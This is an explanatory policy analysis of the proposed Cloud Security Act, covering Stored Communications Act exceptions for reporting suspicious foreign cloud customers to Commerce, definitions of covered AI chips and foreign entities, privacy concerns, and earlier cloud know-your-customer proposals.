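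Salgado and Litt also explained that the Commerce Department could not fix the problem by itself because a regulation cannot override a statute. The department was relying on a general emergency-powers law from the 1970s, and under the usual principles of interpretation such a law does not displace a later, more specific one. Congress could have written an exception for declared emergencies but had not. The Cloud Security Act would add roughly the kind of exception that was missing.

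### How much a provider risks

Under Justia's *§2707. Civil action* (2019), a customer or any other "person aggrieved" can sue a provider that knowingly or intentionally breaks these rules. They can recover actual damages plus any profits the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000. The court may also award lawyers' fees, and punitive damages if the violation was willful. The customer must sue within two years of when it discovered the violation or reasonably could have. The wording does not limit this right to Americans.

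A provider can be liable even if its motives were good. The law-book chapter *§ 8.04 Civil Violations (Section 2707)* describes two cases, against America Online and Verizon Wireless, in which courts refused to make bad faith a condition of liability. They reasoned that such a requirement would make the statute's separate good-faith defense redundant.

That defense protects a provider that relied in good faith on, among other things, a warrant, a court order, a grand jury subpoena or a "statutory authorization". It is a complete defense to any civil or criminal case, including one under another law. But a provider that volunteers a report today has no authorization to rely on unless an existing exception applies.

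The sums are probably small for a company such as Microsoft. A report earns the provider no profit, and the minimum award is only $1,000. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, has held that a plaintiff must prove some actual harm to collect that minimum, although not to collect punitive damages or fees. Actual damages could be larger if a report led BIS to put the customer on the Entity List, but a Chinese company would have to describe its business to an American court to claim them.

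Gottheimer's office was therefore right that the law creates legal risk for a company that wants to flag suspicious behavior. The risk is clearest when the provider names a customer who has committed no fraud and broken no law, which was usually the case with rented chips. But the press release does not mention any provider that withheld a report for this reason. Providers may have had stronger motives for keeping quiet, such as wanting to keep a paying customer, and the bill would not change those motives.

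The statute also doesn't stop a provider from turning customers away, as two small American cloud companies did. It doesn't obviously prevent a provider from publishing the total computing power it rents to Chinese companies either, since nobody could learn about any one customer from a large enough total. The Stored Communications Act was probably not the main reason the big American providers declined to give ChinaTalk those figures.

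### The two new exceptions

The bill would add a paragraph (10) to the exceptions for contents in section 2702(b) and a paragraph (8) to the exceptions for records in section 2702(c). Gottheimer had proposed these exceptions on 17 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the details here come from that amendment. The amendment's section title and the provisions it would amend match the U.S. House's official record of H.R. 9546, so the bill's wording is very probably the same or similar.

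Each exception lets a provider disclose customer data to the Commerce Department for a purpose connected with export controls. The provider must believe in good faith that the disclosure is needed for that purpose, and it may disclose only what is reasonably necessary. The disclosure must also concern a "specified foreign entity", the bill's term for customers with certain ties to China and other adversaries.

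The new exceptions cover disclosures only to the Commerce Department, so a provider could not use them to write directly to the FBI or an intelligence agency. The good-faith standard resembles the one in the existing emergency exceptions, which protect a provider that honestly believes there is a danger, even if it turns out to be wrong. The limit on quantity would bar a provider from sending a customer's whole account if the customer's name and a summary of its usage would be enough. The provider would make that judgment first, and a court would review it only if the customer found out and sued.

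A provider could disclose contents, such as a customer's data and models, only when necessary to comply with export regulations. It could disclose records, such as a customer's name and payment history, for the same reason, and also when the Export Control Reform Act itself requires or authorizes the disclosure. Because "authorizes" covers disclosures the Act permits but doesn't require, the bill treats records as less sensitive than contents. Existing law makes a similar distinction, requiring the government to get a warrant for contents but only a subpoena for a name.

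Judging by the provisions listed in the official record, the bill would not amend section 2707, which contains the good-faith defense. That may matter because one clause of the defense protects providers that decide in good faith that certain named exceptions apply. The clause names the exceptions for orders from foreign governments, which Congress created and added to the defense in the same 2018 law, but it would not name the bill's two new exceptions. The omission is probably minor, because a provider could still invoke the defense for statutory authorizations and the new exceptions contain their own good-faith test. But careful company lawyers, whom the bill is meant to reassure, would notice it.

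### Voluntary reports or required ones

Gottheimer's release says the bill lets cloud providers "voluntarily report suspected misuse" to the Commerce Department. That is accurate in the sense that the bill's new paragraphs in section 2702 permit disclosure but don't require it. The section is titled "Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records", and all of its exceptions are likewise optional for the provider.

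It is less clear that a provider could use the exceptions whenever it became suspicious. The exception for contents applies where a disclosure is needed to comply with export regulations. On a narrow reading, it applies only if a regulation requires the provider to report something to the Commerce Department. Renting was not an export in June 2026, so a provider in Virginia with a Chinese customer training a commercial model had no export rule to comply with. On that reading, the new exception would not have permitted the provider to report.

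On this reading, the bill would matter mostly in combination with another measure, such as a BIS regulation requiring cloud providers to report certain customers. The exceptions would let providers obey that regulation without breaking the Stored Communications Act, which would remove the conflict that Salgado and Litt identified in 2024. Reporting would then be compulsory, but under the BIS regulation rather than the bill. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, could provide a basis for such a regulation. BIS's November 2026 rule includes a reporting condition, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a condition on companies that export or transfer chips.

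On a broader reading, complying with the regulations includes taking sensible steps to avoid breaking them. A provider that suspects a customer of working for Chinese military intelligence may need a license to keep serving that customer, and it could reasonably want to give BIS the facts before deciding what to do. The good-faith standard gives this reading some support because it suggests that Congress would expect providers to act on incomplete information. For records, the word "authorizes" also supports it. The word would add nothing if the exception covered only disclosures that the law requires, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make words redundant.

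Some law must still authorize the disclosure. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department obtain information when it enforces the controls, but a power to demand records does not clearly permit a provider to volunteer them. A court might consider Gottheimer's public statements, although a press release is weak evidence of what a law means.

The narrow reading fits the bill's wording better, at least for contents, but the answer is less clear for records. If the sponsors want providers to be able to report a suspicious customer whether or not a regulation applies, they could settle the matter by having the exceptions refer to a provider's good-faith belief that the customer is misusing the service, and by defining misuse.

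Moolenaar's claim that the bill would require identity checks is much harder to defend. The new paragraphs create exceptions to a ban on disclosure, so a provider could use or ignore them without verifying any customer's identity.

Moolenaar was most likely describing Gottheimer's January draft, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies*. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* described the bill announced in June as a know-your-customer bill "according to the bill's text", in words that closely follow the January draft's heading. The same article quotes Gottheimer on giving companies the legal clarity to report bad actors, which fits the June version. It seems that two versions of the proposal were circulating when the bill was announced, and that the two sponsors' quotations described different ones.

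### One suspicious customer

Suppose a trading company in Singapore rents 1,000 advanced chips from the American provider in Virginia. The payments come from a bank account in Shanghai, and nearly all the connections come from Shanghai too. The provider suspects that the real customer is a Chinese AI company training a chatbot.

Without the bill, the provider may question the customer, refuse to renew the contract, close the account, or ask BIS a general question that identifies nobody. If the customer lied on its application, the provider might rely on the exception for protecting its own rights and property, at some risk. Otherwise it cannot send BIS the customer's name, payment details or connection records until BIS obtains a subpoena or court order, and BIS has no particular reason to seek one.

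Under the bill, the answer depends on which of the two readings applies. On the narrow reading, nothing changes, because renting out chips for a chatbot doesn't break any export regulation and no regulation requires the provider to report it. On the broad reading, the provider could perhaps send the records if it honestly believed it needed BIS's help to work out whether the rental was allowed, but it would struggle to justify releasing any contents.

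The case changes if an engineer repairing a failed server sees a folder of satellite photographs in which someone has labeled warships by type. The provider then has reason to think that the model is for military intelligence. Under BIS's May 2025 policy, the provider may therefore need a license, so there is now a regulation to comply with.

Existing law would let the provider give the photographs to a law enforcement agency if the engineer came across them by accident and they appear to concern a crime. It has no such exception for the customer's name. The provider could stop the work at once, but to apply for a license it would need the customer's consent to tell BIS who the license was for.

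The bill would make the most difference here. The provider could name the customer in its application and include the account's payment and connection records. It could add a few of the photographs if BIS needed them to assess the application, but not the entire training set.

| What the provider wants to send to Commerce | Before the bill | After: chatbot | After: signs of military intelligence |
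|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payments and connections | Needs legal process, consent or another exception | Only on the broad reading | Probably allowed |
| Photographs, training data or the model | Same, or an accidental find that suggests a crime | Very doubtful | Only what compliance requires |
| Total chips rented to Chinese companies, without names | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

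The engineer's discovery was lucky, and few providers would get such a clear warning. BSA pointed out in 2024 that many IaaS providers' contracts bar them from looking at customers' data except in narrow circumstances. The exception for records would therefore be more useful than the exception for contents. A provider always knows who pays the bill and how many chips the customer uses, but usually not what the customer runs on them.

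Contracts could also discourage a provider from reporting, because the bill would remove a ban in one statute but would not cancel contractual promises of confidentiality. If sued for breach of contract in an American court, the provider might use the good-faith defense, which covers cases under "any other law", but a court in Singapore would not have to accept that defense.

### The privacy objection

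Civil liberties groups object in principle to letting companies hand customer data to the government without a judge's involvement. Their most detailed arguments predate the bill and concern the mandatory reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. CDT wrote that the government should obtain subscriber information through existing legal means, such as a subpoena in a criminal investigation. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, agreed with CDT about the conflict with existing law. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* also warned that providers holding large stores of customer data would attract government demands and hackers.

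The bill is milder than the 2024 proposal because it doesn't require providers to report or collect anything. But it would let a provider give the Commerce Department a customer's files without a warrant, and it doesn't require anyone to notify the customer, even afterward. A customer that never learns of a report can't correct a mistake in it. The customer could sue, and the two-year limit doesn't begin until it could reasonably have discovered the disclosure, but it will probably never know that it has a claim.

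A customer's files may also belong to other people. A company like ByteDance could store the messages and videos of ordinary users, including Americans, on the servers it rents. The bill identifies suspect customers by their foreign ties, but their accounts could hold data about people who have none. Providers may disclose only what is reasonably necessary, which gives these people some protection, although they have no say in what counts as necessary.

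The bill also does not limit what the Commerce Department may do with a report. The department could pass the information to an intelligence agency or use it in an unrelated investigation. Existing law is a little stricter about records that the government obtains by compulsion. Under section 2707, an official who willfully discloses such a record violates the statute, unless the disclosure is made in the proper performance of official duties. That provision does not cover information that a provider volunteers under section 2702.

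Existing law requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year on the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures. The bill does not appear to extend this requirement to the new exceptions, so Congress would not learn how often providers used them.

Supporters can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the customers in question are companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and that a company in Shanghai has a much weaker claim to constitutional protection in the US than an American does. Telling the company about a report would also give it time to download its model and move elsewhere. Even when a judge has approved a search, customers often do not learn about it. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) describes how nondisclosure orders can stop a provider from telling a customer that law enforcement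 has obtained its data. Kris considers this a problem and proposes letting customers appoint an independent representative to defend their rights. Those orders also come from a court, whereas under the bill nobody outside the provider and the Commerce Department would need to know about a report.

The strongest argument for the bill is that a subpoena is useless until the government has a suspect, so CDT's preferred route works well only for customers BIS is already investigating. That argument justifies letting a provider disclose a name, some payment details and the number of chips. It is a much weaker justification for disclosing contents, because once BIS has the name, it can ask for a warrant if it has evidence of a crime. An exception limited to records, with an annual count for Congress, would give BIS most of the benefit while intruding less on privacy.

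BSA suggested another approach in 2024, in which foreign customers would report their own large training runs to the US government and providers would only check that they had done so. The provider would then disclose nothing, so the Stored Communications Act would not be an obstacle. This could work for a customer that operates openly, such as Alibaba, but one that hides behind a trading company in Singapore is unlikely to report itself.

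Other members of Congress want to amend the same statute to restrict the government's access. In April 2026, Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding a subsection to section 2702. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035*, would prohibit law enforcement and intelligence agencies from paying for certain customer records that a provider has disclosed to a third party. It is aimed at data brokers, because the statute lets providers give records to anyone outside government, and an agency can then buy from a broker records that the provider could not have given it directly.

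With Democratic Representative Suzan DelBene, Davidson also sponsors a broader bill, the *Email Privacy Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The law still allows agencies to obtain stored messages more than 180 days old without a warrant, according to *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026). The bill would end that rule and let providers tell customers about government requests unless a court forbids it.

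Gottheimer is concerned that providers can't warn the government about foreign companies, while Davidson is concerned that the government can obtain Americans' data too easily. Congress could pass both sets of changes without a direct contradiction, since Davidson's amendment covers records that agencies buy and his bill covers messages that they demand, while under the Cloud Security Act the provider would hand over the information without being asked or paid.

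## Which chips, cloud services and customers the bill covers

A provider could use the new exceptions only if the customer is a "specified foreign entity", the service is a "covered cloud product", and the chips behind the service are "covered integrated circuits". The wording of these three definitions and of the exceptions comes from Gottheimer's June amendment. His January draft had the same customer definition, but it covered only infrastructure services and did not define chips.

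### Chips

A chip can qualify by its export classification or by its performance. The classification route covers products under 3A090, 4A090 and related numbers. "Related" presumably means the ".z" entries for larger products that contain the chips. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS originally used a catch-all phrase for such products, and companies raised concerns about it. In October 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with .z paragraphs in nine named entries, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One of these, 5A002.z, covers servers whose encryption features would otherwise put them in an entry for encryption products. The bill would be clearer if it also named the nine entries.

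The performance route uses TPP, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. It also uses another measure from the export rules, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and BIS counts each such step as two operations. Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest figure counts. BIS ignores the faster speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros in the data, which is why Nvidia's advertised speeds are often twice those used to calculate TPP.

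A chip meets the bill's numerical test if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory or interconnect bandwidth above set limits

Density matters because a manufacturer could otherwise cut a large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960 but would still qualify because its density would also be about 19. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,580 and meet none of the three computing thresholds, but connecting ten times as many chips would be expensive and slow.

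The table applies the thresholds to some well-known chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Meets a computing threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | Yes |
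| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | Not used here | more than 56,000 | Yes |

The B300 figure is an estimate. *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, reported that the proposed B30A would have half the performance of a B300 and more than 12 times that of an H20. If both comparisons are in TPP, a B300 has more than 24 times the TPP of an H20. The A100, released in 2020, exceeds the main threshold by only 4%, so the definition covers almost every Nvidia data center chip that people would now rent for serious AI work.

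Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 required by the second test, so it fails that test even though its density is high enough. It meets the third test's TPP requirement, but its density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), below the required 3.2. On computing power alone, a provider could not use the exceptions for a customer that rented H20s.

The bandwidth limits bring the H20 back under the bill. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the H20's bandwidth, about 4 terabytes per second, is not far below the H200's 4.8, although the H200 has more than six times the processing power. A model answering questions has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, and the processor often has to wait for them. For that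 kind of work the H20 is 20% faster than the H100, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Without a bandwidth test, the definition would have left out a chip that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly rented on offshore servers.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. In 2022 BIS restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia responded by selling China fast chips with slower connections. BIS then dropped interconnect bandwidth from 3A090 in 2023, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. The bill uses the measure again but closes that loophole, because a chip that exceeds a computing threshold qualifies however slow its connections are.

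Apart from bandwidth, the numerical route adds few chips at first, because its three computing thresholds match the lower limits of 3A090 and most chips that meet them already qualify by classification. The thresholds would matter more if BIS loosened 3A090. They also keep the definition separate from licensing policy. Although BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China case by case, the H200 would still be a covered chip, and a provider could still report a Chinese customer that rented one if the other conditions were met.

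The bill is looser than the export rules on chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers. BIS exempts a chip from 3A090 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers and its TPP is below 4,800, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The bill has a similar exclusion but no TPP limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so three of them roughly match the TPP of an H100. Some small cloud companies rent these cards out. The bill may still cover them through the classification route, but the sponsors could settle this by copying BIS's limit. The gap has modest practical importance because gaming cards have less memory and slower connections, which makes them a poor choice for training a large model.

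The Commerce Secretary could change the definition of a covered chip after 24 months, which is a long wait in this industry. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled about every 17 months, or grown by a factor of 2.6 every two years. Faster chips still exceed fixed thresholds, so the thresholds become too broad over time and eventually cover machines that no one considers sensitive. The delay would do more harm if engineers found a way to do advanced work on chips below every limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the export rules.

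BIS can amend 3A090 at any time, but it is uncertain whether the bill's definition would change too. In 2019 the Supreme Court described a general rule that a law citing another by section number adopts the text as it stood when the citing law passed. A court might apply the same rule to a classification number, which would leave the Secretary's delayed power as the only way to update the list. Adding a phrase such as "as amended from time to time" to the bill would settle the question.

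### Cloud services

Cloud companies usually sell two more layers of service on top of infrastructure as a service. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and supplies tools, so a customer can upload data and training code without managing any machines. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as an email system, over the internet.

The bill covers infrastructure products, and also platform and software products that give the customer equivalent computing power. It includes platforms and software because a company that trains a model through a managed platform uses the same chips, for about as long, as one that rents the servers directly. If the bill covered only infrastructure, as the January draft did, whether a provider could report a customer would depend on how it labeled the product. Providers might then have a reason to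 move sensitive customers onto a platform.

It is harder to say whether the bill covers a customer that pays for access to a finished AI model. Such a customer sends questions to a model running on the provider's chips and gets answers back. A large customer could easily keep hundreds of H100s busy this way, using as many chip-hours as if it had rented them.

But a customer using a finished model cannot choose what the chips do. It can't load its own program, train a new model from scratch or take away a copy of the provider's model. The sponsors describe a customer who rents time on chips to get the computing power it would have had by owning them. Gottheimer's office refers to accessing "the same computing power without ever taking ownership of the hardware", which fits a rented server much better than a chatbot subscription. So the better reading is that ordinary access to a finished model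 does not count.

Two kinds of access are harder to classify. Some providers let customers upload their own data to adjust an existing model, which is a form of training on the provider's chips. Such a service probably gives equivalent computing power if the customer can use enough of it. A customer can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them elsewhere, a practice called distillation. Distillation may worry the government more than many chip rentals do, but the definition fits it poorly because the customer benefits from the quality of the answers rather than from computing power.

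The word "equivalent" is open to argument in all of these cases because the bill doesn't define it by a number of chips or operations. The chip thresholds don't settle this, since they apply to each chip and not to the amount a customer rents. An H100 is a covered chip whether a customer rents one for an afternoon or 10,000 for a year. BIS's November 2026 rule, by contrast, has a computing threshold.

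The bill also leaves "advanced AI model" undefined, although it defines "AI model". A court could decide that "advanced" adds nothing, in which case a provider could treat a small photo-sorting program like a leading chatbot. Or it could decide that Congress must have meant something by the word, and it would then have to invent a standard.

BIS drew such a line in the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created classification 4E091 for the parameters of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. The classification applied to models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a court used that figure to interpret the bill, even the 1,000-chip customer in Virginia would fall outside the definition, because 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, a typical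 rate for training, would need about eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could do it in about 11 weeks.

A threshold that high would also miss important models such as V3, which DeepSeek trained with about a thirtieth as many operations and released in December 2024. The simplest fix is to delete "advanced", since the chip definition already excludes most trivial uses.

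### Customers

The sponsors took the term "specified foreign entity" from a tax law. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), better known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, denied clean energy tax credits to companies with certain ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. To do so it added a definition to the tax code, section 7701(a)(51)(B), with five categories. Burton (2025), in *Lender Rep on Specified Foreign Entity Status*, traces the other laws that they cite:

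- Parties that the government has already singled out on security grounds. These include designated terrorist organizations, people and companies under Treasury Department sanctions, parties whose alleged activities led to convictions under espionage, export control or similar laws, and parties that the Commerce Secretary has found to be harming national security.
- Companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It added Tencent in January 2025.
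- Companies on certain lists under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act.
- Six Chinese battery and energy companies that Congress named individually, including CATL and BYD, and their successors.
- "Foreign-controlled" entities.

The last category matters most for cloud computing. It covers the governments of the four countries at every level, their agencies, and any company that is organized under the laws of one of those countries or has its principal place of business there. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but qualifies because its main offices are in China. The category also includes citizens of the four countries, unless they are also citizens, nationals or permanent residents of the United States. Entities that any of these parties control are included too.

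Control means owning more than half of a corporation's stock (by votes or by value), of a partnership's profits or capital, or of the beneficial interests in any other entity. Congress also set a lower standard, which the Cloud Security Act does not use, for "foreign-influenced" entities. These can lose tax credits if one specified foreign entity owns 25% of them or several together own 40%.

| Customer renting the chips | Specified foreign entity? |
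|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese AI company | Yes |
| Singapore company with one Chinese shareholder holding 30% | No, unless it is on a list |
| Singapore company with two Chinese shareholders holding 30% each | Unclear |
| Malaysian company 60% owned by a Singapore company that is 60% Chinese-owned | Unclear |
| Singaporean-owned trading company acting for a Chinese AI company | No, but its client is |
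| Shanghai subsidiary of an American car maker | Yes |
| Chinese doctoral student in Boston on a student visa | Yes |

For the company with two Chinese shareholders, it is unclear whether their holdings are combined to determine control. The tax law adds up the holdings of "one or more" specified foreign entities when it defines foreign-influenced entities, but its definition of control refers to "an entity". That contrast suggests that each shareholder's holding is counted separately and that neither one controls the company. However, federal statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural unless the context indicates otherwise.

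The Malaysian company may fall outside the definition. The tax code attributes indirect holdings in proportion, so the Chinese company at the top of the chain owns only 36% of it (60% of 60%). The Singapore company in the middle owns a majority, but the definition counts control only by governments, citizens and companies based in the four countries, not by companies they control. The phrase "including subsidiary entities" may cover the Malaysian company, though its meaning is not obvious. BIS's 2023 license requirement for chip sales avoids this problem because it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

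Companies listed on American stock exchanges, and on certain foreign ones, get a partial exemption: the control test counts only shareholders whose stakes are big enough that they must report them publicly, because a listed company cannot know every small shareholder. The exemption does not extend to exchanges in the four countries. It also would not help Alibaba, which is listed in New York, because the bill would cover the company based on its location rather than its ownership.

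The definition covers a surprisingly broad range of individuals and American businesses. The doctoral student in Boston would be a specified foreign entity if she rented a single H100 for her thesis, and so would an Iranian dissident living in Canada. A California startup would qualify if a Chinese engineer on a work visa owned 51% of it. This breadth made some sense in a tax law, where the only consequence was losing a credit. Under the bill, the definition would determine whose data a provider may give to the government without a court order. The exceptions would still require a purpose connected with export controls, which would protect most such customers in practice. An exclusion for individuals who live lawfully in the United States would protect those residents more reliably.

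The most surprising omission is the Entity List, since being on it does not make a company a specified foreign entity. If Megaspeed, now on the list, rented chips from an American provider, the provider would still have to show that a Chinese party owned more than half of Megaspeed or that Megaspeed fell into another category. The Commerce Secretary could cover a particular company by formally finding that its conduct harms national security. Adding the Entity List to the bill would be easier, and the bill already covers a list of battery makers through the tax code.

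Borrowing the definition from the tax code also gives the Treasury Department some control over its meaning, because the tax law lets Treasury, not Commerce, issue regulations. The Internal Revenue Service published guidance on the energy credits in February 2026, but Cleary Gottlieb's *New U.S. Tax Guidance on Prohibited Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits* found that it did not clarify what a specified foreign entity is. The agency plans further regulations on that question, according to EY's *IRS provides guidance on prohibited foreign entity restrictions for certain energy credits* (2026). Officials will write those regulations with wind farms and battery factories in mind, but they may also apply to cloud providers.

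The tax rule on timing fits even less well, because it generally bases a company's status on its position on the last day of the tax year. A provider that became suspicious in March could not know who would own its customer in December. A court would probably ignore this rule, since the bill cites only the subparagraph with the five categories, but adding a sentence that says status is determined on the day of the disclosure would remove the doubt.

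Intermediaries are the hardest case in practice. The ownership test depends only on who owns the customer. If Singaporeans own the trading company that rented 1,000 chips in Virginia, that company is not a specified foreign entity, even if a Chinese AI company pays for everything and uses every chip. But the Chinese company is a specified foreign entity, and a report about the account would also concern it, so the provider could argue that the exceptions apply.

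The argument works only if the provider has guessed correctly who the customer is. The bill protects a good-faith belief that a disclosure is necessary, but it is less clear that it protects a good-faith mistake about the customer. If the trading company turned out to be renting chips for a bank in Jakarta, the provider might have disclosed a customer's records without a valid exception. Careful lawyers would therefore advise the provider to stay silent when the real customer is hidden. Extending the good-faith standard to the customer's status would fix this with little downside, because the provider would still need honest grounds for its belief.

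Providers could reduce the risk by asking customers about their ownership before renting to them. Burton describes a similar practice in energy finance, where borrowers ask lenders to promise in writing that they are not specified foreign entities. Such a promise would help with a customer like the Malaysian company, which may never have worked out its own status, but much less with a trading company whose purpose is to hide its client.

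## Checking customers' identities: the January draft and earlier rules

The Cloud Security Act would not require providers to ask customers who owns them. Gottheimer's January draft would have required providers to verify every foreign customer's identity, and in June the Ripon Advance described that draft as if it were the bill. Banks have worked under such identity rules, known as know-your-customer (KYC) rules, for decades. The Commerce Department first set out to extend them to cloud providers in 2021.

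### The draft of 11 January 2026

Gottheimer's five-page January draft would order the Commerce Department to require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" was using their service, providers would also have to send the verification to the US intelligence agencies and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks against hackers.

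Commerce would then work with those agencies to determine whether any such customer was using the service for "malicious cyber-enabled activities". If one was, Commerce would have to bar it from the service.

The department would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations. Within a year it would send Congress a report on how customers use rented infrastructure, what percentage of them are specified foreign entities, how many of those have malicious intent and how it identified them. It would then report annually for five more years and brief Congress within 180 days of the last report. Commerce and CISA would also have a year to report on whether some form of advance screening could keep malicious customers out.

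The draft's title says its purpose is to find out whether specified foreign entities are using American data centers "to train artificial intelligence models", but none of the duties depends on AI. The draft does not require providers to find out what a customer is training, and its ban covers only cyberattacks. ByteDance could have proved its identity, appeared in a report to the intelligence agencies and kept training a chatbot in Virginia. A bakery in Shanghai that rented a small server for its website would also have triggered a report, because the draft sets no minimum amount of computing power and does not mention chips.

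The text looks unfinished in other ways. It gives the work to an "Under Secretary for Industry and Commerce", a post that does not exist (the head of BIS is the Under Secretary for Industry and Security). It sets no penalties and does not define malicious cyber-enabled activities.

A more serious problem is that the draft would make providers send customer records to government agencies but does not add an exception to the Stored Communications Act. A court might decide that Congress implied an exception by ordering the reports, but courts are reluctant to find that one statute has changed another by implication.

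Neither sponsor appears to have explained publicly why the duty to verify customers' identities was dropped. The conflict with the Stored Communications Act would explain why Gottheimer added exceptions to that law, but he could have done that and kept the duty. Expected opposition from cloud companies is a likelier reason. Their trade groups had fought a similar duty in 2024, and a bill that only gives companies a new option is easier to pass.

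### Attempts since 2021

The draft's emphasis on cyberattacks probably comes from *Executive Order 13984* (2021), whose vocabulary it shares. Donald Trump issued the order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to address foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can obtain records. It gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities. Providers would have to keep names, national identification numbers, payment details, and the time and network address of each login. The rules would also let Commerce ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by people in countries where many hackers operate.

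Another part of the order was closer to the June bill. It required the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to recommend ways to encourage voluntary information sharing, including any "liability protections beyond those in existing law" that providers might need. The order therefore contained early versions of both of Gottheimer's approaches.

Commerce missed the deadline by two and a half years. It asked for comments in September 2021 and published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. By then President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had added instructions about AI training and foreign resellers. That order only told Commerce to propose making providers check their customers' identities, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it imposed the checks.

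The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made each provider write a "customer identification program". The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses. It would have had to verify the identities only of foreign customers and of foreign individuals who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers could have chosen their own verification method, as long as it gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered collecting them too burdensome.

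Each program would also have set out what the provider would do when it could not verify a customer, such as refusing to open the account or monitoring it more closely. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and tell Commerce each year how often verification had failed. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties.

The proposal also contained the duty to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, which conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. BIS limited this duty to models that could help with cyberattacks. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had broader concerns. BTW Media quotes her telling Reuters that export-controlled chips "are in American cloud data centres" and that the government had to think about closing that avenue. But the department kept the rule to hacking because it was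 relying on a declared emergency about hacking. Congress does not have that constraint, so the January draft did not need to copy the wording.

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finished or withdrawn it. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists it as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from a similar database, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instructions on AI training and foreign resellers. His own 2021 order appears to remain in force, so Commerce could still require the identity checks without a new law.

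In September 2024, BIS separately proposed mandatory reporting for leading AI developers and cloud providers, according to GRIP's *AI and cloud computing firms to be required to file cyber protection*. These companies would have reported on their own models, computing clusters and security measures, so BIS would have learned little about who was renting chips. This proposal also depended on Biden's order, and BIS does not appear to have completed it. A January 2025 BIS rule did include a KYC vetting form, according to Miller & Chevalier, but it was for companies that design, make and package chips.

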